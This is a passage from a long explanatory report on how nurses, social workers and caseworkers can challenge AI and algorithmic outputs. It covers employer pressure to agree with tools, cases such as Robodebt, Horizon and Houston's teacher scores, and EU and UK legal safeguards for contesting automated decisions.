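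| 10% | 150 | 40 | 26 | 9 times |
| 5% | 400 | 60 | 6 | 19 times |

An analyst has to produce the table, but nurses can discuss it without technical expertise. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% means five extra checks for each additional likely faller, and lowering it from 10% to 5% means more than twelve. If a check takes five minutes, each round requires about 33 hours of nursing time at the 5% threshold, compared with 12.5 hours at 10%. The nurses know whether the ward has that time and what work they would have to drop to make time for the checks.

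A right to have the threshold reconsidered lets staff ask for such a table, propose a different threshold and get an answer from someone with the authority to change it. That person may still refuse, but nurses can check a reason like "we can't spare another 20 hours" against the staffing schedule, whereas they had no way to dispute "the model did well in validation".

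## When professional duty and the employer's expectations conflict

A nurse who asks her hospital to lower an alert threshold has to work with the old one until she gets an answer. If a patient falls in the meantime and the tool gave no alert, her regulator may still ask why she didn't check on him.

A clinician's professional code makes her answerable for each of her judgements, but her employer controls the conditions in which she makes them. The employer chooses the AI tool, decides how many patients she sees in an hour, and may set a target for how closely her decisions match the tool's outputs. Her professional duty conflicts with her employer's expectations when she thinks an output is wrong and acting on that view would take extra time, worsen her appraisal or lead to her dismissal.

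### What the professions ask

In a 2022 statement on AI, the American Nurses Association described technologies that assist in care as "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill". Social workers in England must be accountable for the quality of their practice and the decisions they make, under 2019 standards from their regulator, Social Work England. Under the code of ethics of the National Association of Social Workers in the United States, members "generally should adhere to commitments made to employers", but should not let an employer's policies or orders "interfere with their ethical practice of social work". A social worker whose manager allows two minutes to check a note that needs twenty can't both keep to the time limit and check the note properly.

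Regulators could define a proper check, but they disagree about whether they should. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes a roundtable in May 2026 where participants discussed guidance that would prevent mistakes with AI from turning into disciplinary cases. Some worried that detailed rules might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI, and that the rules would soon be out of date. The second worry is stronger, because people can follow detailed rules and still be accountable. Drivers are responsible for their driving even though there are speed limits, and a rule such as "replay the recording for every statement about risk" would at least let a social worker know what she is accountable for.

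### When disagreeing takes longer than agreeing

Overriding an output often takes extra work, such as getting a supervisor's approval in Allegheny County or writing a reason in Sweden. These rules have a sensible purpose, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes, a caseworker who doubts six outputs in a day loses an hour by overriding them.

Nurses in the call centres of Kaiser Permanente, a large American non-profit health insurer and care provider, describe a similar pressure. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) draws on interviews with seven current and former nurses. They said managers routinely criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes, and that call time counts towards their monthly scores. Pa Vue, who has represented colleagues in performance meetings, said she had seen nurses get lower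 scores for following their professional opinion instead of the software's recommendation. She remembered losing points herself for repeating advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem. Another nurse told KFF Health News of "an unwritten rule" of 12 minutes per call.

Kaiser denies this. It told The Markup that it does not use average call time to assess staff or enforce limits, and that the tools in its call centres support quality assurance under human review. It declined to answer questions about how it uses AI to evaluate nurses. The nurses' accounts are allegations on which no court or regulator has ruled, and some came from union representatives shortly before contract talks. One representative, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, said she had not seen anyone fired over long calls. A request for state records in 2024 found no patient complaints about call times, though patients may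 not know when a nurse is hurrying.

Kaiser's denial and the nurses' accounts could both be accurate, because an average is different from a limit on each call. Sanchez once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him. Suppose a nurse takes 500 calls a month, averaging 12 minutes. One 65-minute call raises her monthly average by about six seconds, which no reasonable manager would notice. But if managers question every call over 15 minutes, they will question her about the calls on which patients needed her most.

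According to nurses at Kaiser, the company also tested an AI tool that rated their empathy and tone of voice. The test ran from the summer of 2024 until that November, ending after nurses had circulated a petition. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, says in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) that she struggled with this kind of technology because her voice is hoarse. A manager who listened to one of her calls could probably tell hoarseness from coldness, but a manager who saw only the score would have no reason to listen.

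### When agreement is the target

The most direct pressure on professionals is a target for matching the AI's output. UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm is the largest seller of private Medicare plans for older Americans, owns naviHealth. The naviHealth tool nH Predict projects how many days a patient will need in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported that internal documents set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

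If that goal applied to every patient, staff had no room for judgement, because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average, anyone who let one patient stay four days longer would have had to cut four days from other patients' stays.

Patients and their families sued in 2023 over UnitedHealthcare's alleged use of a faulty AI model to deny coverage. Citing STAT, their complaint alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who didn't follow the model, regardless of whether patients needed more care (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*). The insurer says the tool is "a guide" and calls the claim that it makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise".

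The court has not ruled on those allegations. The judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, which depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the insurer to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's refusals of such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). That increase doesn't show whether the refusals were wrong or whether staff felt free to disagree. On 1 September the court let the defendants amend their answer and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for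 naming experts to 14 October, according to the docket of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026).

The court refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's source code and rules, but they may not need either to find out whether the company punished staff for disagreeing. Appraisal forms and warning letters would show that, and reading them takes no technical expertise.

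### When a prediction becomes a yardstick

A tool can put pressure on staff even if nobody asks them to agree with it. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report an experiment at the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each new jobseeker would be out of work, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The experiment covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

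The service wanted caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. In a simple model of that aim, the best amount of effort is

e = αb ÷ β,

where b is how long the person would be out of work without extra help, α is how much the caseworker cares about shortening that time, and β is how costly effort is to her. The model assumes that a given effort shortens everyone's unemployment by the same proportion, so it saves more days for someone facing 300 days than for someone facing 60.

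Caseworkers did the opposite. When they saw a prediction of 90 days or less, they became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month, and the effect faded as the predicted time grew longer. The tool helped jobseekers with short predictions leave unemployment faster, with no change in their later wages, but they weren't the people the service had set out to help.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. If a jobseeker is still out of work after 150 days, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the case was hard or the help was poor. The delay looks like the caseworker's fault if the tool predicted 60 days, but nobody will question it if the tool predicted 300. The effect was largest when the caseworker also expected a short spell, which fits this explanation because she then had a realistic chance of meeting the prediction. A preference for easy cases is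 a less likely explanation, because caseworkers who saw no prediction held no more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly than with others.

This is a plausible explanation of the results rather than a finding, because nobody observed supervisors blaming anyone. Few caseworkers had much formally at stake. In an earlier Swiss survey, 23% had written targets linked to the performance index, while 57% had supervisors who discussed the measures without such targets. Staff also seem to have rearranged their time around very poor predictions, which explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates.

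A recommendation can instead reduce blame. Arni and Körtner cite Albright's finding that bail judges who follow a recommendation face less blame if the defendant reoffends. The wish to avoid blame may therefore lead a professional to agree with a recommendation, but also to try to do better than a prediction.

### Blame for the person who signed

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls one result of these arrangements a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even with little control over it, and that this similarly protects the system and the people behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck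 open, but a control panel light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed.

British social workers are in a similar position with AI-written notes. Councils choose the tools and set the caseloads but do not sign the notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that social workers are fully accountable for their use of these tools despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026).

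Suppose an AI-written note wrongly records suicidal thoughts, a social worker signs it, and a court relies on it. It would be fair to hold her responsible if she had the recording, training on the errors the tool makes, and twenty minutes to check the note, but skipped the check to get home early. If the tool had already deleted the recording and her manager had filled the time it saved with new cases, she would have had no realistic way to find the error. Most real cases will fall between these, so an inquiry needs to examine what the employer provided as well as what she did.

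A good argument for keeping the signature meaningful is that if nobody answers personally for a note, nobody has much reason to read it carefully. But several parties can answer for different failures: the social worker for the check she was able to make, the council for the time and training it gave her, and the vendor for faults it knew about and didn't disclose.

### The employer's case

Employers have good reasons to expect staff to follow a tool most of the time. Most of the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers who departed from their tools' outputs made results worse. Clients with the same problem also have a claim to the same treatment, and an employer can't offer that if each professional uses the output as she pleases.

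Time limits also protect people, including those still waiting. A nurse who spends 12 minutes on each call answers 30 calls in six hours, and one who spends 18 minutes answers 20. The ten callers left waiting may include a parent whose child has asthma. Cost matters too, because money spent on longer calls can't pay for more nurses on a ward.

Some tools may also save lives when staff act on them. According to 404 Media, Kaiser estimates that its Advance Alert system, which analyses hospital patients' data every hour, saves 500 lives a year. This is Kaiser's own figure, but if it is roughly right, a nurse who habitually ignores the alerts endangers patients, and the hospital has to be able to correct her. Professionals don't always put the client first either. In the Joint Research Centre's study, HR and banking professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

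None of this justifies a fixed target for how often professionals agree with a tool. If a tool is right in 85 of 100 cases, a professional who corrected all 15 errors and changed nothing else would agree with it 85% of the time. She would fail an appraisal that required 95% agreement, even though all her decisions were correct.

### Legal protection for overrides

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override AI. The same day he signed AB 1979, another bill on professional judgement. The California Nurses Association had sponsored both.

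California's AB 1979 takes effect in January. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent professional judgement when AI informs care, and it bars AI from independently doing work that the law reserves for licensed staff. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses clinical social workers and some therapists, supported the bill, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026). Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that the bill's definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

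AB 2575, as passed by the legislature, would have barred employers from retaliating against someone providing direct patient care solely for overriding an AI output or relying on one (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575*, 2026). She would still have had to meet the normal standard of care and follow her employer's written policies, except any that required her to defer to the tool.

Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced this, lacks the expertise to decide questions about clinical standards. The bill was meant to avoid that problem by not requiring the commissioner to make a final ruling on whether the care met the standard. But the objection has some force, because if a hospital claims it disciplined a nurse for bad nursing and not for the override, it is hard to judge whether that is the real reason without some assessment of the nursing. The commissioner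 could have asked the nursing board for an opinion, which would have been slower but better informed.

The bill also addressed the moral crumple zone. Under AB 2575, a vendor or hospital could not have escaped liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the tool was a "superseding cause", the legal term for a later event that breaks the chain of responsibility for a harm. The vendor or hospital could still have presented evidence that the clinician shared the fault. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United had welcomed both bills as a way to hold companies accountable. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom did not discuss the liability provision in his veto message, so his view of it is unknown.

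Another new California law forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A manager could presumably still read a low score, agree with it and sign a warning. An older California law forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. This law covers a nurse who reports a faulty tool, but it is less clear whether it covers one who simply overrides the tool. EU law protects people who oversee automated decisions, but only on digital labour platforms such as delivery apps.

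Collective agreements are another source of protection. In 2025 Kaiser agreed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks, which took more than 150 hours, and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The agreement commits both sides to AI that will "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". It also sets up a task force of five union and five management members, who can discuss concerns about matters such as performance evaluation and make recommendations.

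The two sides disagreed most about when staff should become involved. The unions wanted a role from the moment someone defines the problem a tool is meant to solve. Managers doubted this was practical, because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions. The task force now has to work out a process for early involvement. The call-centre nurses bargain separately, through the California Nurses Association, so this agreement does not settle their complaints.

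### Objections to Robodebt

Staff can raise a correct objection and still change nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented examples of staff objecting to an automated process, although it used simple data matching and arithmetic, not AI.

From 2015, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. When it lacked detailed figures, it spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other six. The calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits and had to prove that she owed nothing.

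Lawyers in one of the responsible departments warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging might not be lawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on such cases, needed no technical expertise to see the problem. She wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 because she believed the scheme was taking money from people who didn't owe it, but the scheme continued.

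The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. Days later, a court declared one woman's debt invalid in a case brought with Victoria Legal Aid. By then, the scheme had claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt shows that a clear explanation from someone who knows the work may not be enough when senior people are committed to a scheme and its savings. It isn't evidence of how often staff objections fail, because a scheme that managers quietly fix after a complaint never reaches a Royal Commission.

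### What a professional can do

If a client is in immediate danger, the professional should protect them first and deal with the paperwork afterwards. Otherwise, it usually makes sense to start with the least risky step.

A professional who disagrees with an output should first record her dissent that day, with the same details as for an override, and in the official record if it has room. This seldom gets anyone into trouble, though a manager may come to see her as difficult. She runs a greater risk if she records an objection and then follows the output anyway, because the note proves she knew of the problem. She should also not take copies of client files home, because that could be a serious breach of confidentiality.

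Next she can ask a supervisor a question that needs a definite answer, such as "The tool projects discharge on day 17, but Mrs Lee can't yet climb the stairs to her flat. Do you want me to discharge her?" The supervisor then has to take part in the decision, whereas they could answer "I'm worried about the tool" with simple reassurance. If the supervisor is the person who has to meet the target, or answers only in passing, she can send a short email confirming what they agreed.

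If that fails, she can refuse to sign. This is easiest to defend when a document contains something she believes is false or has had no chance to check. Her employer may treat the refusal as misconduct, and the client may wait longer for a service. She can make both less likely by offering to sign something accurate, such as a corrected note or a statement that she has checked only the passages about risk against the recording.

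A union or regulator can act on a pattern that one person can't prove. According to The Markup, the California Nurses Association asks members to report new AI tools, and it stopped a pilot programme that would have replaced nurses with cameras at the bedsides of confused patients. But a union has its own priorities, and may put a dispute that affects hundreds of members ahead of one nurse's appraisal.

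Regulators can be slow. In July 2026, NUHW (2026), a union of health workers, complained to California's health insurance regulator about Kaiser's system for directing mental health patients to care, and said the regulator had still not dealt with the practices in its complaint from a year earlier. The union's claims are allegations, and Kaiser has said it remains focused on timely, high-quality care, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. The professional should also choose carefully which regulator to approach. A body that inspects hospitals or insurers can investigate the employer, but her licensing body deals mainly with individuals and may begin by asking about her own conduct.

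Disclosure to a journalist or campaign group carries the most risk. She could lose her job, and also her licence if she reveals anything that identifies a client. Whistleblowing laws often protect a report to a regulator more readily than one to the press. British law, for example, sets stricter conditions for going to the media. Some of the Kaiser nurses would speak to The Markup only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Anyone considering this step should get independent legal advice before making contact, because a lawyer can do much less to protect her once the story is out.

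## Building a fair procedure for challenging outputs

A caseworker who can only email her supervisor or ring a journalist has no real way to challenge an output. Her employer can give her one by setting up a procedure in advance that lets staff and clients object to an output and guarantees them an answer. The procedure needs eight steps, each mainly serving one of Leventhal's six rules, which describe how people judge procedures but were not written as a guide to designing them.

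| Step | What the person gets | Leventhal's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that a tool was used, and for what | Ethicality |
| Facts and reasons | The data about her and what decided the result | Accuracy |
| Review | Someone new to the case who can change the result | Bias suppression |
| Suspension | A pause in the decision if harm is near | Correctability |
| Reasoned answer | A written reply to her points by a fixed date | Consistency |
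| Appeal | A second review by someone independent of the first reviewer | Correctability |
| Correction of the tool | A repair, and a search for others with the same error | Consistency |
| Protection from reprisal | Safety from punishment for objecting | Representativeness |

### What each step has to do

A fair procedure starts with notice, because people can't object to a tool they don't know about. The notice should come with the decision and explain the tool's part in it, for example: "A computer program recommended refusing your application, and a loan officer then decided." Staff need notice earlier, before a tool starts scoring them, so they can keep their own records.

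Organisations often give reasons that don't help people object. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses letters in which the Swedish employment service explained decisions made with a tool it launched in 2020. One letter told a jobseeker that the main factors were her time out of work, her unemployment history, her city and her working time. It didn't say whether each factor had counted for or against her, or how close she had come to a different result. Software wrote these reasons from a template. A caseworker signed the letter, but the service told caseworkers not to change the reasons. Jobseekers who were refused a place got written reasons only if they asked.

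A better model is *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. It suggests that a person may need to know which data a loan decision used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. A roofer who learns that the system used only data from January to March can see what to dispute.

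The reviewer should be new to the case, because people tend to defend a decision they have already made. She needs the original records, any new evidence, and the power to change the result without the first decision-maker's consent.

Suspending a decision while someone challenges it matters because a correction can come too late. Suppose a benefits office stops payments of £600 a month and takes a month to decide each challenge. Of every 100 challenges, 20 succeed. If the office keeps paying all 100 people in the meantime, £48,000 goes to people who weren't entitled to it, though the office may recover some of that. If it pays no one, 20 people go without £600 they were owed, and a later refund won't undo an eviction. But suspension can be dangerous when the decision protects somebody else. For example, a father's objection to a child-protection score shouldn't delay a visit to his child.

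The answer to a challenge should address the points the person raised and name the reviewer. Zerilli and colleagues found signs in earlier research that people are less likely to accept an algorithm's output without question when they are accountable for the decision. Written reasons also let an appeal body check whether similar cases got similar treatment.

When a challenge exposes a fault in the tool, the organisation should look for everyone else the fault affected, since most of them will not have complained. The procedure has to protect clients as well as staff from reprisal. A tenant may keep quiet about a wrong score if she thinks she will lose the housing officer's goodwill by complaining.

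### Houston's teachers and scores nobody could verify

The Houston school district in Texas used a statistical system called EVAAS to judge its teachers. It estimated pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributed the difference between the estimated and actual results to the teacher. The district could dismiss teachers partly because of low scores. SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, treated its source code and methods as trade secrets.

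The US Constitution forbids a public employer to take away a protected interest in a job without due process, which includes a fair chance to contest the grounds. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers and their union claimed that the district's use of evaluation scores violated this right. A federal judge in Texas, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss the claim before trial. He reasoned that scores could be wrong for many reasons, from a typing mistake to a fault in the code, and that teachers had no meaningful way to check theirs.

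The scores also depended on one another. In a much simpler version of the calculation, three teachers' pupils improve by 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If a clerk left out some results and the third teacher's pupils really improved by 14, the average becomes 8 and the scores change to −4, −2 and +6. The second teacher drops from average to below average, although her own pupils' results have not changed. To verify her score, she also needs data on the other teachers' pupils.

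The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everybody's results. So even a teacher who proved a mistake might not get it corrected.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public employer makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm that can't meet minimum due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. He rejected the teachers' other main claims, including that the system was too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, so the ruling doesn't establish that the scores were wrong.

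The district settled the case in October 2017, before trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not verify, and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Any employer could adopt the same rule for its own tools. A score that can't be checked might still prompt a conversation with an employee, but it shouldn't count against her in a dismissal.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

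Sub-postmasters run local post offices in the UK under contract. From 1999 the Post Office gave them an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up. Many paid from their savings. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, brought criminal cases against more than 900 people.

A sub-postmaster could count the cash and be sure she had taken nothing, but she couldn't show why the Horizon software recorded a shortfall. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, so she had to ring a helpline. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults.

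The law of evidence in England and Wales made this worse. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it burdensome. Courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant only had to produce some evidence of a fault, but in practice she had to ask her accuser for it, often without knowing what to ask for.

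Sub-postmasters eventually won a civil case as a group. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

The presumption still applied after the convictions were overturned. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming it in January 2025, and it remained in force when the call closed in April. Bringing back the old rule would have its own drawback, because almost every trial now involves computer records, and few people dispute that a phone recorded a text message correctly. The ministry suggested that reform leave out routine material such as messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, and concentrate on evidence that software generates.

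EVAAS was a statistical model, and Horizon was ordinary accounting software whose faults engineers could in principle trace line by line. Faults in a large language model are much harder to trace, so a challenger who has to find the fault herself is likely to do even worse.

An internal procedure can avoid the sub-postmasters' predicament by requiring whoever holds the records to produce them. A caseworker should have to give a plausible reason for doubting an output, such as a payslip that doesn't match. The employer should then have to show that the output was right. If the employer can't, the output should carry no weight in that case.

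### Feeling fairly treated and being able to correct an error

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) examines how fair people consider algorithmic decisions about employees. It reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and another in an organisation with 1,654. People thought a decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person made the same decision. They assumed the algorithm used less accurate information because it reduced people to numbers and left out context.

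In *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions on public employees' procedural justice*, Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees tended to see automation as fairer for simple decisions and a human manager as fairer for complex ones. This seems reasonable, because a travel claim follows a formula and a manager can only add mistakes or favouritism, whereas an appraisal depends on circumstances that a formula may miss.

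In the experiment by Meers and colleagues, merely mentioning a human check raised carers' ratings of an AI-assisted assessment. An employer could easily exploit this reaction by announcing a human review that takes ten seconds.

All three studies measured what people thought of a procedure, which can easily differ from how well it corrects errors. Suppose two employers each have 20 wrong scores that staff have challenged. The first gives everyone a friendly hour with a senior manager and corrects two scores. The second uses a blunt online form and an analyst, who corrects 16. Staff may well prefer the first procedure until they compare results. People can also distrust a sound procedure because it involves software.

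Perceptions of fairness still matter, because people won't use a procedure they think is rigged, and then nobody learns of the errors. But to judge whether challenges work, an employer could put known errors from closed cases through the procedure, as it would to test its reviewers, and count how many are corrected. It shouldn't use a satisfaction survey for this.

The share of successful challenges is easier to collect but harder to interpret. The ICO advises organisations to track it because the system may be faulty if reviewers often change its outputs. A low share could mean that the tool is good, that reviewers defer to it, or that people with strong cases have given up.

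### What EU law requires, and from when

European law now covers several of the eight steps, though each law protects different people and some duties don't apply yet.

| Provision | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Users of these systems assign capable overseers and inform the people affected | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
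| AI Act, Article 86 | Users explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with doubts |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Platforms provide human oversight, explanation and review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Organisations provide safeguards for fully automated decisions | 5 February 2026 |

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the amending regulation. The duties will now apply first to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, staff evaluation, credit scoring and public benefits, and later to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. They may therefore apply to a recruiter's tools before a nurse's.

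Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Before using such a system on workers, an employer must inform them and their representatives. For Annex III systems, the organisation must also tell clients and applicants that the system helps to make decisions about them. Organisations must keep any high-risk system logs they control for at least six months. An employer that accepts challenges for a year should keep the logs for longer than six months, or the evidence may be gone before a challenge arrives.

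Articles 14 and 26 give overseers the means to override an output, but they don't protect overseers whose employers punish them for doing so. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblowing rules to people who report breaches of the Act. That helps someone who reports an unlawful system, but not a nurse who overrides a lawful system's output, because she hasn't reported a breach.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to review or change the decision. The article doesn't cover diagnostic tools that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

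It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect, and a court may have to decide. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 requires no explanations before then.

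The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to the European Union, even a new copy of a system counts as old if the maker had already put the same model on the market before those dates. A private bank might therefore use an unchanged credit-scoring tool for years without having to give borrowers an explanation under Article 86. Borrowers would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions.

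### Stronger rights for platform workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) contains the most complete set of rights. It covers work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps. A carer who gets her shifts through such a platform may be covered, but a nurse on a hospital's payroll isn't, even if similar software schedules them both.

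Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee and override automated decisions. These people must have protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job, which the AI Act does not provide. A human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, with workers' representatives involved.

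Under Article 11, workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the authority the role requires. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't, and must take steps to prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use.

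The platform must rectify such a decision within two weeks of adopting it, but has two weeks from the worker's request for a review to reply. On a literal reading, a worker who asks on day 10 could wait until day 24 for an answer, ten days after the deadline for rectifying the decision. A national law could avoid this by starting both periods on the day of the request.

Other articles protect workers who complain. If a worker shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Workers' representatives, who may lack technical expertise, can also bring in an expert of their choice when a platform plans to introduce or substantially change such a system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays the expert's reasonable costs.

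Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Passing that date doesn't automatically give every platform worker these rights. Under EU law, someone can sometimes rely on a directive directly against a public body after the deadline, but not against a private company, and most platforms are private. In a country that is late, a worker can ask the courts to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. She may also be able to claim compensation from the state, but that won't quickly restore her account.

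### What UK law requires

The UK used to prohibit most fully automated decisions with serious effects, but now allows them more widely if there are safeguards. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. An organisation must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO expects a response within a month, or three months if the request is complex.

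These safeguards apply only to significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement". In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists what the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
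- consider the data and factors behind the decision

The human should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain fully automated. Typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either, so if a British bank's consultants worked as CleverLoan's do, the bank would be making automated decisions even with a person at the desk.

The regulator published the guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reported that the final version was expected later that year, ahead of a statutory code of practice. An employer can use the criteria now but should check for changes before building a policy on them.

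Many employers seem to fall short of the criteria. On the same day as the draft, the regulator published findings from its contact with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that these employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. They may not be typical, and the finding doesn't show how many applicants they wrongly rejected. But a rejected applicant at such a firm may have rights to an explanation and a human review that neither she nor the recruiter knows about.

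If a recruiter really considers an application, the decision is no longer fully automated, and the applicant loses the specific right to contest it under Article 22C. But the recruiter may have relied on a wrong score in good faith. An employer can close this gap by offering the same steps to everyone, whether or not a human took part in the decision.

Administrative law also forbids public officials to surrender their discretion to a policy or a tool. Zerilli and colleagues point to a related rule against improper delegation. When the law gives a power to a minister, only the minister or the department's staff may use it, unless the law allows otherwise. A benefits office that treats a vendor's score as final may therefore have handed its decision to a company with no legal power to make it. A claimant could raise this objection even if she can't prove the score was wrong.

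The same guide recommends barring people from interfering with a machine that clearly outperforms them. The two positions are compatible if the office divides the task. Software can calculate a claimant's income, and staff needn't redo the sum by hand, but an official must still decide whether the law entitles the claimant to the benefit. That official must also be able to act when somebody shows that the income data are wrong.

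### A caseworker challenges a client's score

In an invented case, a British council uses a tool that scores benefit claims from 1 to 100 for the risk of overpayment. Any score above 80 automatically stops payments. Mr Adeyemi, a care assistant, scores 91 and loses £600 a month. His caseworker, Priya, thinks this is wrong.

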